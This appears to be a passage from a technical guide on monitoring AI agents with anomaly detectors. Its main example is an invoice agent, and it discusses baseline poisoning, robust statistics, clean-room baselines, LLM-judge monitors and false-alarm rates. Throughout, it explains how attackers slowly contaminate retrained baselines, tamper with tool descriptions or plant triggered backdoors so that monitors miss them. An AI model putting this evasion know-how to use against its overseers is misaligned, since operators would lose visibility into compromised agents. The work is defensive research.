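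With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Junk traffic in the training data doubled the miss rate when it increased average traffic on the affected links by about 4%, and raised it to 24% when the increase was about 10%. An attacker who added junk traffic gradually needed less of it. When the junk traffic grew by 5% each week and the detector retrained on it, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* also reports, for the same kind of detector, that slow poisoning needs much less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

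Using more than four patterns did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced a defence that replaces PCA with a robust method, which a minority of extreme measurements cannot easily distort. The same kinds of poisoning had much less effect on this method.

Robust estimation can catch the attack on the invoice agent when few days in the baseline window are contaminated. With three contaminated days in a 30-day window, a 60-message day scored only 2.3, below the threshold. If the operator replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a measure based on the median distance from it, the same day scores about 3.4 and raises an alert. With 15 contaminated days it scores about 0.7, because half the window is contaminated. Robust estimation also doesn't help a rolling baseline detect the slowly growing attack, because after a month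 every day in the window contains malicious messages and no day stands out.

### Detectors in industrial plants

Poisoning was much harder in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), a study that used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. An attacker who controls one sensor might report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. The detector was an autoencoder that learned how the sensor readings normally relate to one another. It was retrained regularly, but only on data that had raised no alert, so the attacker had to poison it in steps small enough to pass as normal.

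The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could not hide any of ten recorded attacks at full size. It could hide four after the researchers made them smaller. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of these, and a lower alert threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons why the attacks were hard to hide. Physical laws link the readings, so a false water level conflicts with the measured flow into the tank. The network also had few parameters, which made it hard to change its response to the attack without causing false alarms on normal data.

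A 2022 extension of this work by Kravchik and colleagues partly reverses the finding. They retested seven of the water-plant attacks, and the simpler of their two poisoning methods hid all seven from a detector that used very short stretches of data. Six could still be hidden when the detector used longer stretches. In a simulated chemical plant, all four attacks forced a shutdown. Without poisoning, each had caused between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three caused none, and the fourth caused alerts only shortly before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

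Attack size probably explains much of the difference. Many of the recorded attacks in the 2020 study involved readings far outside the normal range. In the later study, the researchers recreated the attacks from normal data, and no false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the normal range. Additional sensors are evidently not enough protection, since the later detectors also modelled three or four related signals.

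Some defences helped. Lowering the threshold made several attacks fail, and using longer stretches of data made most attacks slower to prepare. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples to defeat one detector and five to defeat another that used stretches of a different length, but 62 to defeat the two combined. Poisoned samples designed for the autoencoder failed in every test against a network with a different architecture, although they weakened that network's response.

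Detectors for agents are probably harder to poison than those for the backbone network but easier than those for the water plant. Every payment the invoice agent makes should have a matching order and ledger entry, so a detector that models these together is harder to poison than one that only counts messages. But no physical law prevents an agent from sending another email, and a rolling baseline can also gradually learn a new relation between emails and ledger entries.

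### Relearning after a major change

After a change of model, an operator may discard the old baseline and build a new one, which gives an attacker another chance to contaminate it. At the rate assumed earlier, one compromise per 1,000 agent-days, the chance of a compromise during a 30-day learning window is about 3%. Four such windows a year add up to 120 days of learning and raise the chance to 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. In a fleet of 500 agents, about 57 would have a contaminated baseline at some point in the year, compared with 15 for a single window. A rolling baseline is always learning, so the chance over a year is about 31%.

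These figures leave out compromises that begin between learning periods. In those cases, the detector already has a finished baseline and may catch the attack. If it doesn't, and the attack is still active when the next learning period begins, the new baseline will include the attack from the first day.

Relearning also leaves gaps in monitoring. If the detector raises no alerts while it learns, four 30-day learning periods a year leave the agent unmonitored for about a third of that year. The operator can keep the old baseline running during these periods, but it will also raise alerts about whatever the new model does differently.

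### How closed alerts return to the baseline

Excluding flagged data from updates, as in the industrial studies, keeps obvious attacks out of the baseline, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to sudden legitimate changes. If the invoice agent's workload rises from 40 to 60 messages overnight, 84% of the new days raise an alert, and the update excludes those days. The baseline can catch up only if an analyst closes these alerts as harmless and returns the days to the training data. If the analyst closes a real alert by mistake, the attack enters the baseline in the same way.

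In the earlier example of 1,000 invoice sessions, the detector flagged 8 of the 10 compromised sessions and 20 healthy ones. Suppose an analyst correctly closes the 20 false alarms but also closes 2 of the 8 real alerts by mistake. The next baseline then contains 994 sessions, including the 2 compromised sessions that the analyst misjudged and the 2 that the detector missed. These 4 sessions make up only 0.4% of the baseline, but they are the attacks that look most like ordinary work. If the baseline is a list of known destinations, a single wrongly closed alert can add the attacker's address to it.

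The operator could leave all 28 flagged sessions out of the new baseline, whatever the analyst decided. The baseline would then contain 2 compromised sessions out of 972, or 0.2%. But it would also lack the 20 unusual healthy sessions, so similar ones would continue to raise false alarms. An analyst who sees the same false alarm every week is likely to check it less and less carefully, and may eventually dismiss a real alarm that looks similar.

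### What a change test can show

An operator can compare an agent's behaviour at two points in time, such as before and after a planned update, instead of updating a baseline continuously. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) describes a test that needs access only to the agent's answers. The operator asks the same questions several times on both dates, turns the answers into numbers and measures the distance between the two sets. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the software repeatedly mixes the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two sets and measures the distance again. If random splits rarely produce a distance as large as the original one, the agent's behaviour has probably changed.

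Bridgeford and Helm applied the test to 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress and drew on their tweets from successive periods. The agents' answers changed over time on all three topics. On public health, the changes clustered around the COVID-19 pandemic (p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker on general politics and could have been chance (p = 0.11), and there was no such pattern on candy and chocolate, the control topic (p = 0.96). This supports the view that the pandemic caused the shift on public health, but the researchers needed control questions and a well-known outside event to reach that conclusion. In simulations, the test had a false alarm rate of 5% to 10%, against a target of 5%.

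A test can detect changes only in what it measures. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a test for software updates that compares several features of an agent's behaviour at once. The test can therefore detect that an agent has switched to a different set of tools, even if the agent completes as many tasks as before. A test that measured only the success rate would miss this, and would also miss an attacker who copies every invoice but lets the agent finish its work.

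None of these tests can show whether a change was legitimate, because that depends on who caused the change and whether they were allowed to make it. Helm and colleagues point out that the shift their monitor measures can come from an attacker or from healthy agents adapting to new facts. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every attacker. This is plausible for monitors that measure only behaviour, since the invoice agent's message counts were the same in both cases.

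A record of planned changes can help explain a shift in an agent's behaviour. If the operator installs a new model on Tuesday and the agent's behaviour changes that day, the new model is the likely cause. If nobody changed anything that day, the shift deserves a closer look. But the record can't rule out an attack even when the dates match, because an attacker may have tampered with a tool that was part of the same update.

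## How to obtain a baseline that can be trusted

An operator who suspects contamination can clean the recorded traces or use information from other sources. Cleaning methods look for a minority of records that differ from the rest, so they cannot help if an attacker was active throughout the baseline window. Outside information, such as a recording from a sealed test environment or a comparison with other agents, can expose such an attack, provided the attacker has not corrupted that source too.

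### Statistics that a few bad days cannot move

A baseline of daily counts can withstand a few bad days if the operator replaces the mean with the median (the middle value once the counts are sorted) and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the counts from their median. For normally distributed counts, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD, so the operator can multiply the MAD by 1.48 and keep the alert threshold of three standard deviations.

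With three contaminated days in 30, using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) raised the score of a 60-message day from 2.3 to 3.4, enough for an alert. The three days move the median only from 40 to 40.7, because it depends on how many days lie above it, not how far above. The MAD is about 3.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7, so the score is (60 − 40.7)/5.7, or about 3.4.

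| Contaminated days out of 30 | Median | Standard deviation from MAD | Score of a 60-message day, mean and standard deviation | Score of a 60-message day, median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 59.3 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the median and MAD, the average attack day falls below the threshold after five contaminated days, compared with two for the mean and standard deviation. These robust statistics also remove the advantage of a very large attack, because they barely depend on its size. After four contaminated days with a million extra messages each, the next such day would score over 160,000, compared with about 2.5 under the mean and standard deviation.

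Robust statistics fail once half the days are contaminated. With 15 contaminated days, the median is 50, and both the healthy and the compromised days lie about ten messages away from it, so neither group stands out. With 27 contaminated days, the baseline reflects the attacker's behaviour, so an average healthy day scores −3.4 and raises an alert.

The median also works on only one number at a time. Robust versions of the Mahalanobis distance handle several features together, but Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that these versions scale poorly to complex security data with many dimensions. A list of call sequences has no median. For baselines like these, the operator has to find and remove the contaminated records.

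### Voting on small slices of time

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cleaned recordings of network traffic in which nobody had labelled the attacks. They assumed that in a long enough recording, any particular attack occupies only a few short periods. Their data covered 500 hours of traffic to three servers.

The researchers cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a separate detector on each. An attack in hour 50 could contaminate only the detector trained on that slice, and the other 99 would still flag it as abnormal. All 100 detectors then labelled every packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. The researchers removed each packet for which the share of "abnormal" labels exceeded a limit. They trained a new detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours.

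The limit determines how widespread an attack must be to stay in the data after the vote. At a limit of 35%, an attack stays if at least 65% of the detectors have learned it as normal. A lower limit removes attacks that are more widespread, but it also removes more of the rare legitimate traffic.

Cretu and colleagues tried this cleaning on the training data of two existing detectors, both of which examine short sequences of bytes. Without cleaning, Anagram missed every attack on all three servers because it had learned them from its training data as normal traffic. With cleaning, it caught all of them, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.01–0.07% to 0.10–0.34%. The detection rate of the other detector, Payl, rose from 0% to 77%, from 40% to 61% and from 64% to 87% on the three servers. The test data contained only 70 to 99 attack packets per server, all from four attacks on forum software,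 so Anagram's perfect score may not extend to other attacks.

The researchers then placed a packet from one of these attacks in every slice and in the data the detectors voted on. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

An agent's operator has much less data than a busy web server produces. If the operator cut the invoice agent's 800 or so sessions into 100 slices, each detector would learn from only eight sessions and would probably flag a lot of legitimate work. Ten slices of 80 sessions are more realistic. An attack on three consecutive working days would then contaminate two slices, and the other eight detectors could outvote the two trained on them. But an attacker who diverts one invoice in ten leaves about eight diverted invoices in every slice, so all ten detectors may accept them.

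The vote may also remove a legitimate month-end backlog, since the backlog appears in only one or two slices. A detector using the cleaned baseline would then raise a false alarm at the end of every month.

### Cleaning with a neural network

A neural detector can look for contaminated records while it trains. The method developed in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses the suspected anomalies as examples of what to reject. Deep SVDD, the network described earlier that gathers normal cases around a central point, can be trained this way.

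The operator first guesses what share of the training data is anomalous, say 10%. In each batch, the software ranks the records by how badly they fit the normal group and labels the worst 10% as anomalies. The network is then trained to pull the other records towards the centre of the normal group and push the labelled ones away. The software repeats the ranking as the network improves, so the labels can change. A softer version treats each suspected anomaly as half normal and half anomalous, which limits the damage from a wrong label.

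In one test on small photographs, a detector trained on clean data had an AUC of 95.7%, which fell to 91.3% with 10% contamination. Removing suspected anomalies from the training data raised it to 93.5%, and both versions of the new method raised it to 94.9%. The user must still guess the contamination share, but on these photographs the firmer version lost at most 1.4 points when the guess was off by five percentage points.

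The firmer version can do harm, however. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, firm labels lowered the AUC from 76.0% without treatment to 59.6%, while soft labels raised it to 79.2%. On one set of network-intrusion data with 10% contamination, firm labels lowered the F1-score from 98.4% to 89.1%, while soft labels left it almost unchanged at 98.6%. Qiu and colleagues warn that firm labels are risky when the software mistakes normal records for anomalies, because it then learns to reject legitimate behaviour. The softer version is the better choice for an agent's operator, who cannot check the labels.

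Masakuna and colleagues propose a method that does not require guessing what share of the data is contaminated. The software trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, while its output is still unstable, and after each round measures how closely its reconstruction of each record matches the original. This similarity changes smoothly for most normal records but tends to fluctuate for anomalies. The software summarises each record's fluctuation as one number, removes the records with unusual values and passes the rest to any detector the operator chooses.

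The researchers tested the method with eight detectors on ten datasets, including several of network attacks. Cleaning improved the F1-score by 11.2% and accuracy by 7.3% on average. The method became unreliable when contamination exceeded about 23%. It also removed up to 10% of the records from data that contained no anomalies. For the invoice agent, that could mean losing 80 of 800 healthy sessions. These would probably be the unusual ones, such as a first invoice from a new supplier, and similar sessions would later raise false alarms.

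Methods that work without a known contamination share may have less of an advantage than it seems. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a preliminary 2024 study by Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, gave three simple detectors wrong figures for the share and tested them on six datasets. Accuracy often stayed about the same and sometimes improved. However, all three detectors became less accurate on credit card fraud, where anomalies are very rare, and the study did not cover neural networks.

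None of these experiments used traces from AI agents. Cleaning can reasonably be used to list suspicious sessions for a person to check before the baseline is used. But if an attacker was active in most sessions, the list may consist mainly of uncompromised ones.

### Recording in a sealed environment

The operator can avoid much of the cleaning by recording the baseline where an attacker cannot reach the agent. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a firewall that learns an agent's permitted behaviour from past traces. Dang assumes that someone has verified these traces as benign, for example by collecting them in a sandboxed "clean-room" environment, and explicitly excludes attacks on the recording stage from Praetor's guarantees.

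For the invoice agent, a clean room would contain a private mail server, a copy of the supplier database and a payment service that moves no money. The operator would build the agent from verified parts, with an empty memory and new credentials, and feed it invoices written or checked by employees. Any message the agent sent to an address that appears in neither the instructions nor the test material would be suspicious from the first session.

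Running the agent on test invoices, with its email routed to a private mail server, can expose a compromise that would have been active throughout a live baseline window. If a tampered tool makes the agent copy every invoice to an outsider, the copies arrive at the private server, where an employee can see them. A dormant backdoor remains hidden unless a test invoice happens to contain its trigger.

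An agent that has run for months may have a tampered memory or stolen credentials. The operator can build a fresh copy from verified parts, give it last month's invoices in the clean room and compare its traces with those of the live agent. If only the live agent sends the invoices to an outside address, the cause is something the fresh copy lacks. But if the malicious instruction is in one of the invoices, both agents may follow it.

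Cretu and colleagues used a similar idea for packets that their detector flagged as suspicious. A heavily monitored copy of the server would process each packet, and the monitoring would show whether an attack took place. They reserved the copy for suspicious packets because the two monitoring tools they considered slowed a server by 20% to 4,400%. Replaying an agent's session is also slow and costly, so it makes sense mainly for sessions that a cleaning method has picked out.

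A clean-room baseline has to include rare legitimate work. By default, Praetor keeps a step in its model only if it occurred at least three times in the same context. If one invoice in 100 requires a currency conversion, the operator needs about 630 test invoices for a 95% chance of recording at least three conversions. Employees can write extra test invoices for rare cases they know about, but live work will still contain cases that nobody thought of.

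### Comparing sibling agents

Many companies run several agents that do the same job, so they can compare each agent with the others. Suppose ten branches each have an invoice agent, and the healthy agents' monthly averages are around 40 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 5 between branches. An agent that averages 60 is 4 standard deviations above the healthy average, even if an attacker has controlled it since its first day. The comparison assumes only that most of the other agents don't share its compromise.

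If the branches differ more in size, with a standard deviation of 10 messages, the same agent scores only 2.0. The operator can correct for size by counting messages per invoice. A healthy agent sends one reply per invoice, whereas the compromised one sends 1.5 messages. Comparing siblings also helps to distinguish an attack from drift, because a new version of the language model should change all ten agents, while stolen credentials change only the agent they belong to.

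The closest experimental evidence again comes from Cretu and colleagues, whose three servers shared models of the traffic each had classified as abnormal. The servers did not share models of normal traffic, because normal traffic varies too much between sites. If a lasting attack had contaminated one server's baseline, the other two could supply a model of that attack.

The researchers contaminated one server at a time with each of the four forum attacks, leaving the other two servers free of that attack. Detection at the affected server fell to between 45% and 52% on average, and sharing models between the servers restored it to 100%. The simplest way to combine the models was to delete everything from the local baseline that another server's model classified as abnormal. This took less than half a minute, but it also deleted some legitimate behaviour and roughly doubled or tripled the false-positive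 rate. Rechecking the training packets against the other servers' models avoided that increase and took between 11 and 33 minutes.

That condition fails when all siblings share the poisoned part. If the ten invoice agents load the same tampered tool description, they all send 60 messages a day, and each has an anomaly score close to zero when compared with the others. In the fleet of 500 agents described earlier, attackers had compromised 15 one by one, and the other 485 would be a good baseline. But a poisoned software package could compromise all 500 in one update. An operator can reduce this risk by running a few siblings on a different model or with a different supplier's tools, although those siblings will also differ from the rest for harmless reasons.

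### Tasks with known answers

An operator can also test an agent directly. For example, an employee writes an invoice from an invented supplier and lists what correct handling involves. The agent must find the matching order, enter the right amount in the ledger and reply to the supplier. It may read other records along the way, because language models do not always solve a task in the same order, but it must not contact any other address or change bank details.

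This check doesn't require a record of the agent's past behaviour, because the tester knows in advance how the agent should handle a test invoice. An agent that copies every invoice to an attacker fails the first time it is tested. The change test described earlier compares an agent's answers on two dates, so it can't detect a compromise that was already present on the first date.

An intermittent attack takes more tests to detect. If the attacker diverts one invoice in ten at random, one test has a 10% chance of exposing the diversion, 22 tests have a 90% chance and 44 have a 99% chance. The operator can mix these tests into a month of ordinary work. The test invoices must look real, because an attacker who recognises them can leave them alone. An attacker who targets one large supplier will also ignore invoices from an invented one, so some tests should use the names of real suppliers.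 Tests are least useful against a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, since only someone who knows the phrase can test for it.

### Deriving permitted behaviour from the task

The task can define what an agent may do. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model reads the user's request and the documentation of the available tools before the agent starts work, and writes a policy for that one task. Software checks every tool call against the policy and sends forbidden calls back to the agent, which can try another way, so the user does not have to approve each exception. Shavit's plans, described earlier, follow the same principle.

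A policy based on what the task needs does not depend on past behaviour, so an attack gains no advantage from having run for a long time. If the task is to pay one invoice, the policy should not permit the agent to send a copy to an unknown address, even if it has sent a thousand such copies before. The main weakness is that a person or a model has to predict what the task will need. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites CaMeL, which works out the expected steps from the user's request and holds the agent to them. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where the next steps depend on what the agent finds.

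The method also assumes that the request and the tool documentation are genuine. An attacker could rewrite a tool's description and claim that every payment requires a confirmation sent to a certain address. A model that reads this description before writing the policy may permit the confirmation. The operator therefore needs to verify the documentation as carefully as the tools.

### Judging each action against the request

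An operator who doesn't want to predict every step can have a second language model judge each action in turn. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source security framework from Meta that combines a detector for manipulative prompts, an analyser for generated code and a component called AlignmentCheck. In AlignmentCheck, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and judges whether the agent is still working towards what the user asked for.

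A monitor that checks each action against the agent's instructions needs no baseline, so baseline contamination cannot affect it. If nothing in the request calls for a copy to an outside address, the thousandth copy is as suspicious as the first. The monitor still misses some attacks and stops some legitimate work. For example, if the company's accountants asked for the copies but nobody wrote this into the agent's instructions, the monitor may flag every one.

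If an attacker has added the copies to the agent's instructions, a monitor that reads those instructions will approve the copies. The monitor should therefore read a reference version of the instructions that neither the agent nor anyone with access to the agent can change. A false account number in an invoice is harder to catch, because the user did ask the agent to pay the account stated in the invoice. To catch it, the company needs to check the number against a supplier register or phone the supplier.

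Other recent systems look similar but learn from past runs. Praetor represents the agent's work as a network of permitted steps, each consisting of a tool call, up to three preceding calls, and limits on the arguments. If a customer-service agent has always read a ticket, written a summary and then sent an email, Praetor blocks an attempt to send the email straight after reading the ticket.

Dang reports that, on a benchmark of attacks on agents, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor in three structured workflows, compared with 12.8% against a scanner that examines each call separately. Praetor also caused 2.0% of benign tasks to fail. When attackers replaced words in the arguments with synonyms, 18% of attempts succeeded, so Dang recommends exact lists of permitted values for sensitive arguments.

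All this depends on clean traces. If the customer-service agent had already sent three emails to an attacker straight after reading a ticket, Praetor could permit that path. The minimum of three occurrences removes a single attack from the baseline, but not one repeated three or more times. If someone compiled the exact lists from the same traces, the attacker's address would be on them too.

Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal's own system, combines learned behaviour with a language-model judge. It records where each argument in a tool call came from, such as the user's request, a trusted contact list or an email from a stranger. A classifier trained on earlier runs then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the system checks whether the sensitive arguments are known values from trusted sources. If that check is inconclusive, the language model compares the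 call with the user's request. On two benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of benign runs.

The order of these checks matters if the earlier runs were contaminated. A classifier that has learned the attacker's pattern as legitimate will allow the call at once, so the call never reaches the language-model judge, which could have detected the conflict with the request. An operator could reduce this risk by also sending the judge all payments and a random sample of other permitted calls. Sequeira and Iqbal also assume that the system prompt, the tools and the underlying model are trustworthy, so the system is not meant to stop a compromise of those parts.

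### An order of work for a new agent

The operator should begin with the components, because every later step relies on them. For the invoice agent, this means checking that the model, tools and packages match the versions their suppliers published, reading the tool descriptions, and starting with an empty memory and new passwords. The version check does not detect a poisoned version that the supplier itself distributed. Examining each tool separately is not enough either. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads database records and another that updates projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each is harmless on its own and passes inspection, but an agent that uses one after the other can publish confidential records.

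The operator then runs the agent in the clean room on ordinary invoices, rare cases and tasks with known answers. Employees read the traces and look up every destination in them before the software builds a baseline. A cleaning method can help them choose which sessions to read first. If nobody can explain something in the traces, the operator should delay the launch.

The next step is to compare the agent with its siblings, ideally including one that uses different components. Siblings working in other branches can reveal conditions that the clean room lacked, such as month-end backlogs. A behaviour that all siblings share still needs an explanation, because it may come from a poisoned package they all use.

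The agent should go live only then, at first with low payment limits and a monitor that compares its actions with the task. Live work will differ from the clean room, so the detector will raise false alarms about legitimate cases that the tests did not cover. The operator can add these cases to the baseline after checking each one. Switching the detector back to automatic learning for the first few weeks would be easier, but it would give an attacker a chance to contaminate the baseline, which the clean room was meant to prevent.

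## Why most alerts are false when compromises are rare

A clean baseline gives a detector its best chance of recognising an attack, but most of its alerts can still be false. Healthy sessions vary, so a few of them always score above the threshold. If compromised sessions are rare, even a small share of healthy sessions is enough to produce more alerts than the compromised ones do.

### How precision follows from prevalence

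Suppose a company runs 250 agents like the invoice agent. Together they handle 10,000 sessions a day, and attackers control 10 of those sessions. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 8 of the 10 compromised sessions and about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones. Only 8 of the 108 alerts are real, so precision is about 7%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any fleet. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen session is both compromised and flagged with probability πR, and both healthy and flagged with probability (1 − π)F. Precision is the compromised share of all flagged sessions:

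precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For this fleet the formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), so 7.4% of alerts are real. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so F must be πR/(1 − π), or about 0.08%. That would mean 8 false alerts a day instead of 100.

Raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only to 9%, because recall would grow by just a quarter. The false-positive rate can change by a much larger factor, and reducing it to 0.1% would raise precision to 44%. The table shows precision for other combinations, all at 80% recall.

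| Compromised sessions | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |

In a fleet where attackers control one session in 10,000, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% produces more than 100 false alerts for every real one. The same detector looks excellent on a test set in which half the sessions are attacks.

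The absence of an alert is much more reliable. Of the 9,892 sessions that the detector doesn't flag, only 2 (0.02%) are compromised. But this is mostly because compromises are rare. Calling every session healthy without looking would be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody has good figures for the share of agent sessions that attackers control. The share can also change suddenly. If a poisoned software package arrived after the baseline window closed and compromised 500 of the 10,000 sessions in one day, the same detector would produce 400 true alerts and 95 false ones, a precision of 81%.

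### A million audit records a day

Axelsson worked through this problem for intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which produced a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that affected ten records each, so 20 records in a million belonged to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably had other duties, would handle the alarms.

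Even with perfect recall, this site needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. (The 1999 paper misprints this as "0.66%".) At the same false-positive rate, a detector with 70% recall has 58% precision. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall, because 1,000 healthy records raise alarms along with the 20 real ones.

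People tend to misjudge what a positive test result means because they look at the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates this base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared published test results with what his imaginary site would need, which he put at a recall of 70% with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but the evidence on them was thin because he found only one suitable report. Across all types of detector, several had rates 10 to 1,000 times the target, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their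 alarms would have been real. Some detectors came close to the target, including the best of those that look for patterns of known attacks.

He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit records while the number of intrusions was unlikely to grow as quickly. The same could happen with agents. If the company doubles its sessions to 20,000 a day and attackers still control 10 of them, precision falls from 7% to 4%.

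### Actions, sessions and days

A false-positive rate of 1% can apply to tool calls, sessions or whole days of an agent's work, and the number of false alerts depends heavily on which unit is used. Suppose each session in the fleet consists of five tool calls and each agent handles 40 sessions a day. Suppose also that the ten compromised sessions belong to ten different agents and contain one malicious call each. The table applies the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate to each unit.

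| What the detector judges | Number per day | Compromised | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 50,000 | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Agent-days | 250 | 10 | 8 | 2.4 | 77% |

If a product description gives a false-alert rate of 1% and an operator assumes it applies to sessions, they will plan for about 100 false alerts a day. If the rate applies to calls, there will be 500, spread over about 490 sessions, because a healthy session of five calls has a 4.9% chance of raising at least one false alert.

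The assumed recall of 80% is unrealistic for judging whole days, although that option looks best in the table. One diverted invoice among 40 barely changes an agent's daily totals, so a detector that looks only at those totals would miss nearly all of the ten. A reviewer would also have to search 40 sessions after each alert to find the suspicious one.

Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem. In the longer version of his paper, he groups the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. The officer then receives three alarms a day instead of 30, but precision stays at 66%. Because each intrusion fills a whole event, real alarms fall by the same factor of ten as false ones.

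Axelsson also considers the objection that someone using a stolen identity may leave far more traces than his example allows. Similarly, if all ten compromised sessions belonged to one agent, the detector would flag about eight of that agent's 40 sessions, whereas a healthy agent averages 0.4 false alerts a day. Ranking agents by number of alerts would put the compromised one at the top. But false alerts can also cluster, for example when one branch takes on many new suppliers at once.

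### How balanced test sets hide false alarms

Tests of detectors for AI agents usually contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would meet. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Praetor, Agent-Sentry and Skynet. In the test sets that mixed healthy and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied this share. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

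At the upper end of this range, 86% of the sessions in one of Zavrak's datasets were attacks, so an evaluator could flag every session and still reach a precision of 86%. His best detector on that dataset, which combines many decision trees, flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of benign ones. With so many attacks, these rates give a precision of about 99%. In the fleet of 10,000 sessions, they would produce 9 true alerts and about 709 false ones, a precision of 1.3%.

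Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical work, all generated by one language model. AgentDojo, the benchmark with the networking-event attack described earlier, supplied 2,294 compromised and 392 benign runs recorded from five language models. Most of the detectors, like Zavrak's, learned from labelled attacks, but the precision formula applies to them equally.

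One of these detectors was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features. It used the number of calls to each tool and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as trace length. Its AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy session, was 87.9% on AgentDrift. The researchers set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, the detector flagged 77.1% of the attacks and 19.2% of the healthy sessions.

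At these rates, if attackers controlled 2% of sessions, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. An analyst who audited 1,000 sessions would receive 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. At a prevalence of 0.1%, as in the fleet, precision would be 0.4%.

The AUROC doesn't show this because it compares one attack with one healthy session, so it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. It also covers every threshold, including many that would flag too many healthy sessions to be useful. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 93.6%, which looks only slightly better, but its precision at 2% prevalence was 23.8%, three times as high. It reached this with a lower recall of 68.2% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

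Two other detectors were almost perfect on AgentDrift. One, which counted words and word pairs in the full text of every step, flagged none of the 825 healthy test sessions. But a test of this size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which would mean 40 false alerts a day in the fleet. For an alert to have even odds of being real, the rate must be below 0.08%. To show that with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to run about 3,750 healthy sessions without a false alert.

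The near-perfect score also depended heavily on how AgentDrift was made. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces but in only 5% of the attacked ones. Masking dates and names hardly lowered the score, because many other pieces of template text also distinguished attacked traces from benign ones. AgentDojo had a similar flaw. Five fixed phrases from its planted instructions appeared in 99.6% of compromised traces and in no benign trace, so searching for them detected compromises almost perfectly, although a real attacker would have no reason to use them.

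### Healthy sessions that look compromised

The mix of healthy sessions also affects precision. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are healthy traces designed to resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary healthy traces but 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 11.7% if all healthy sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure is for their test set, in which hard negatives made up 27% of the healthy sessions.

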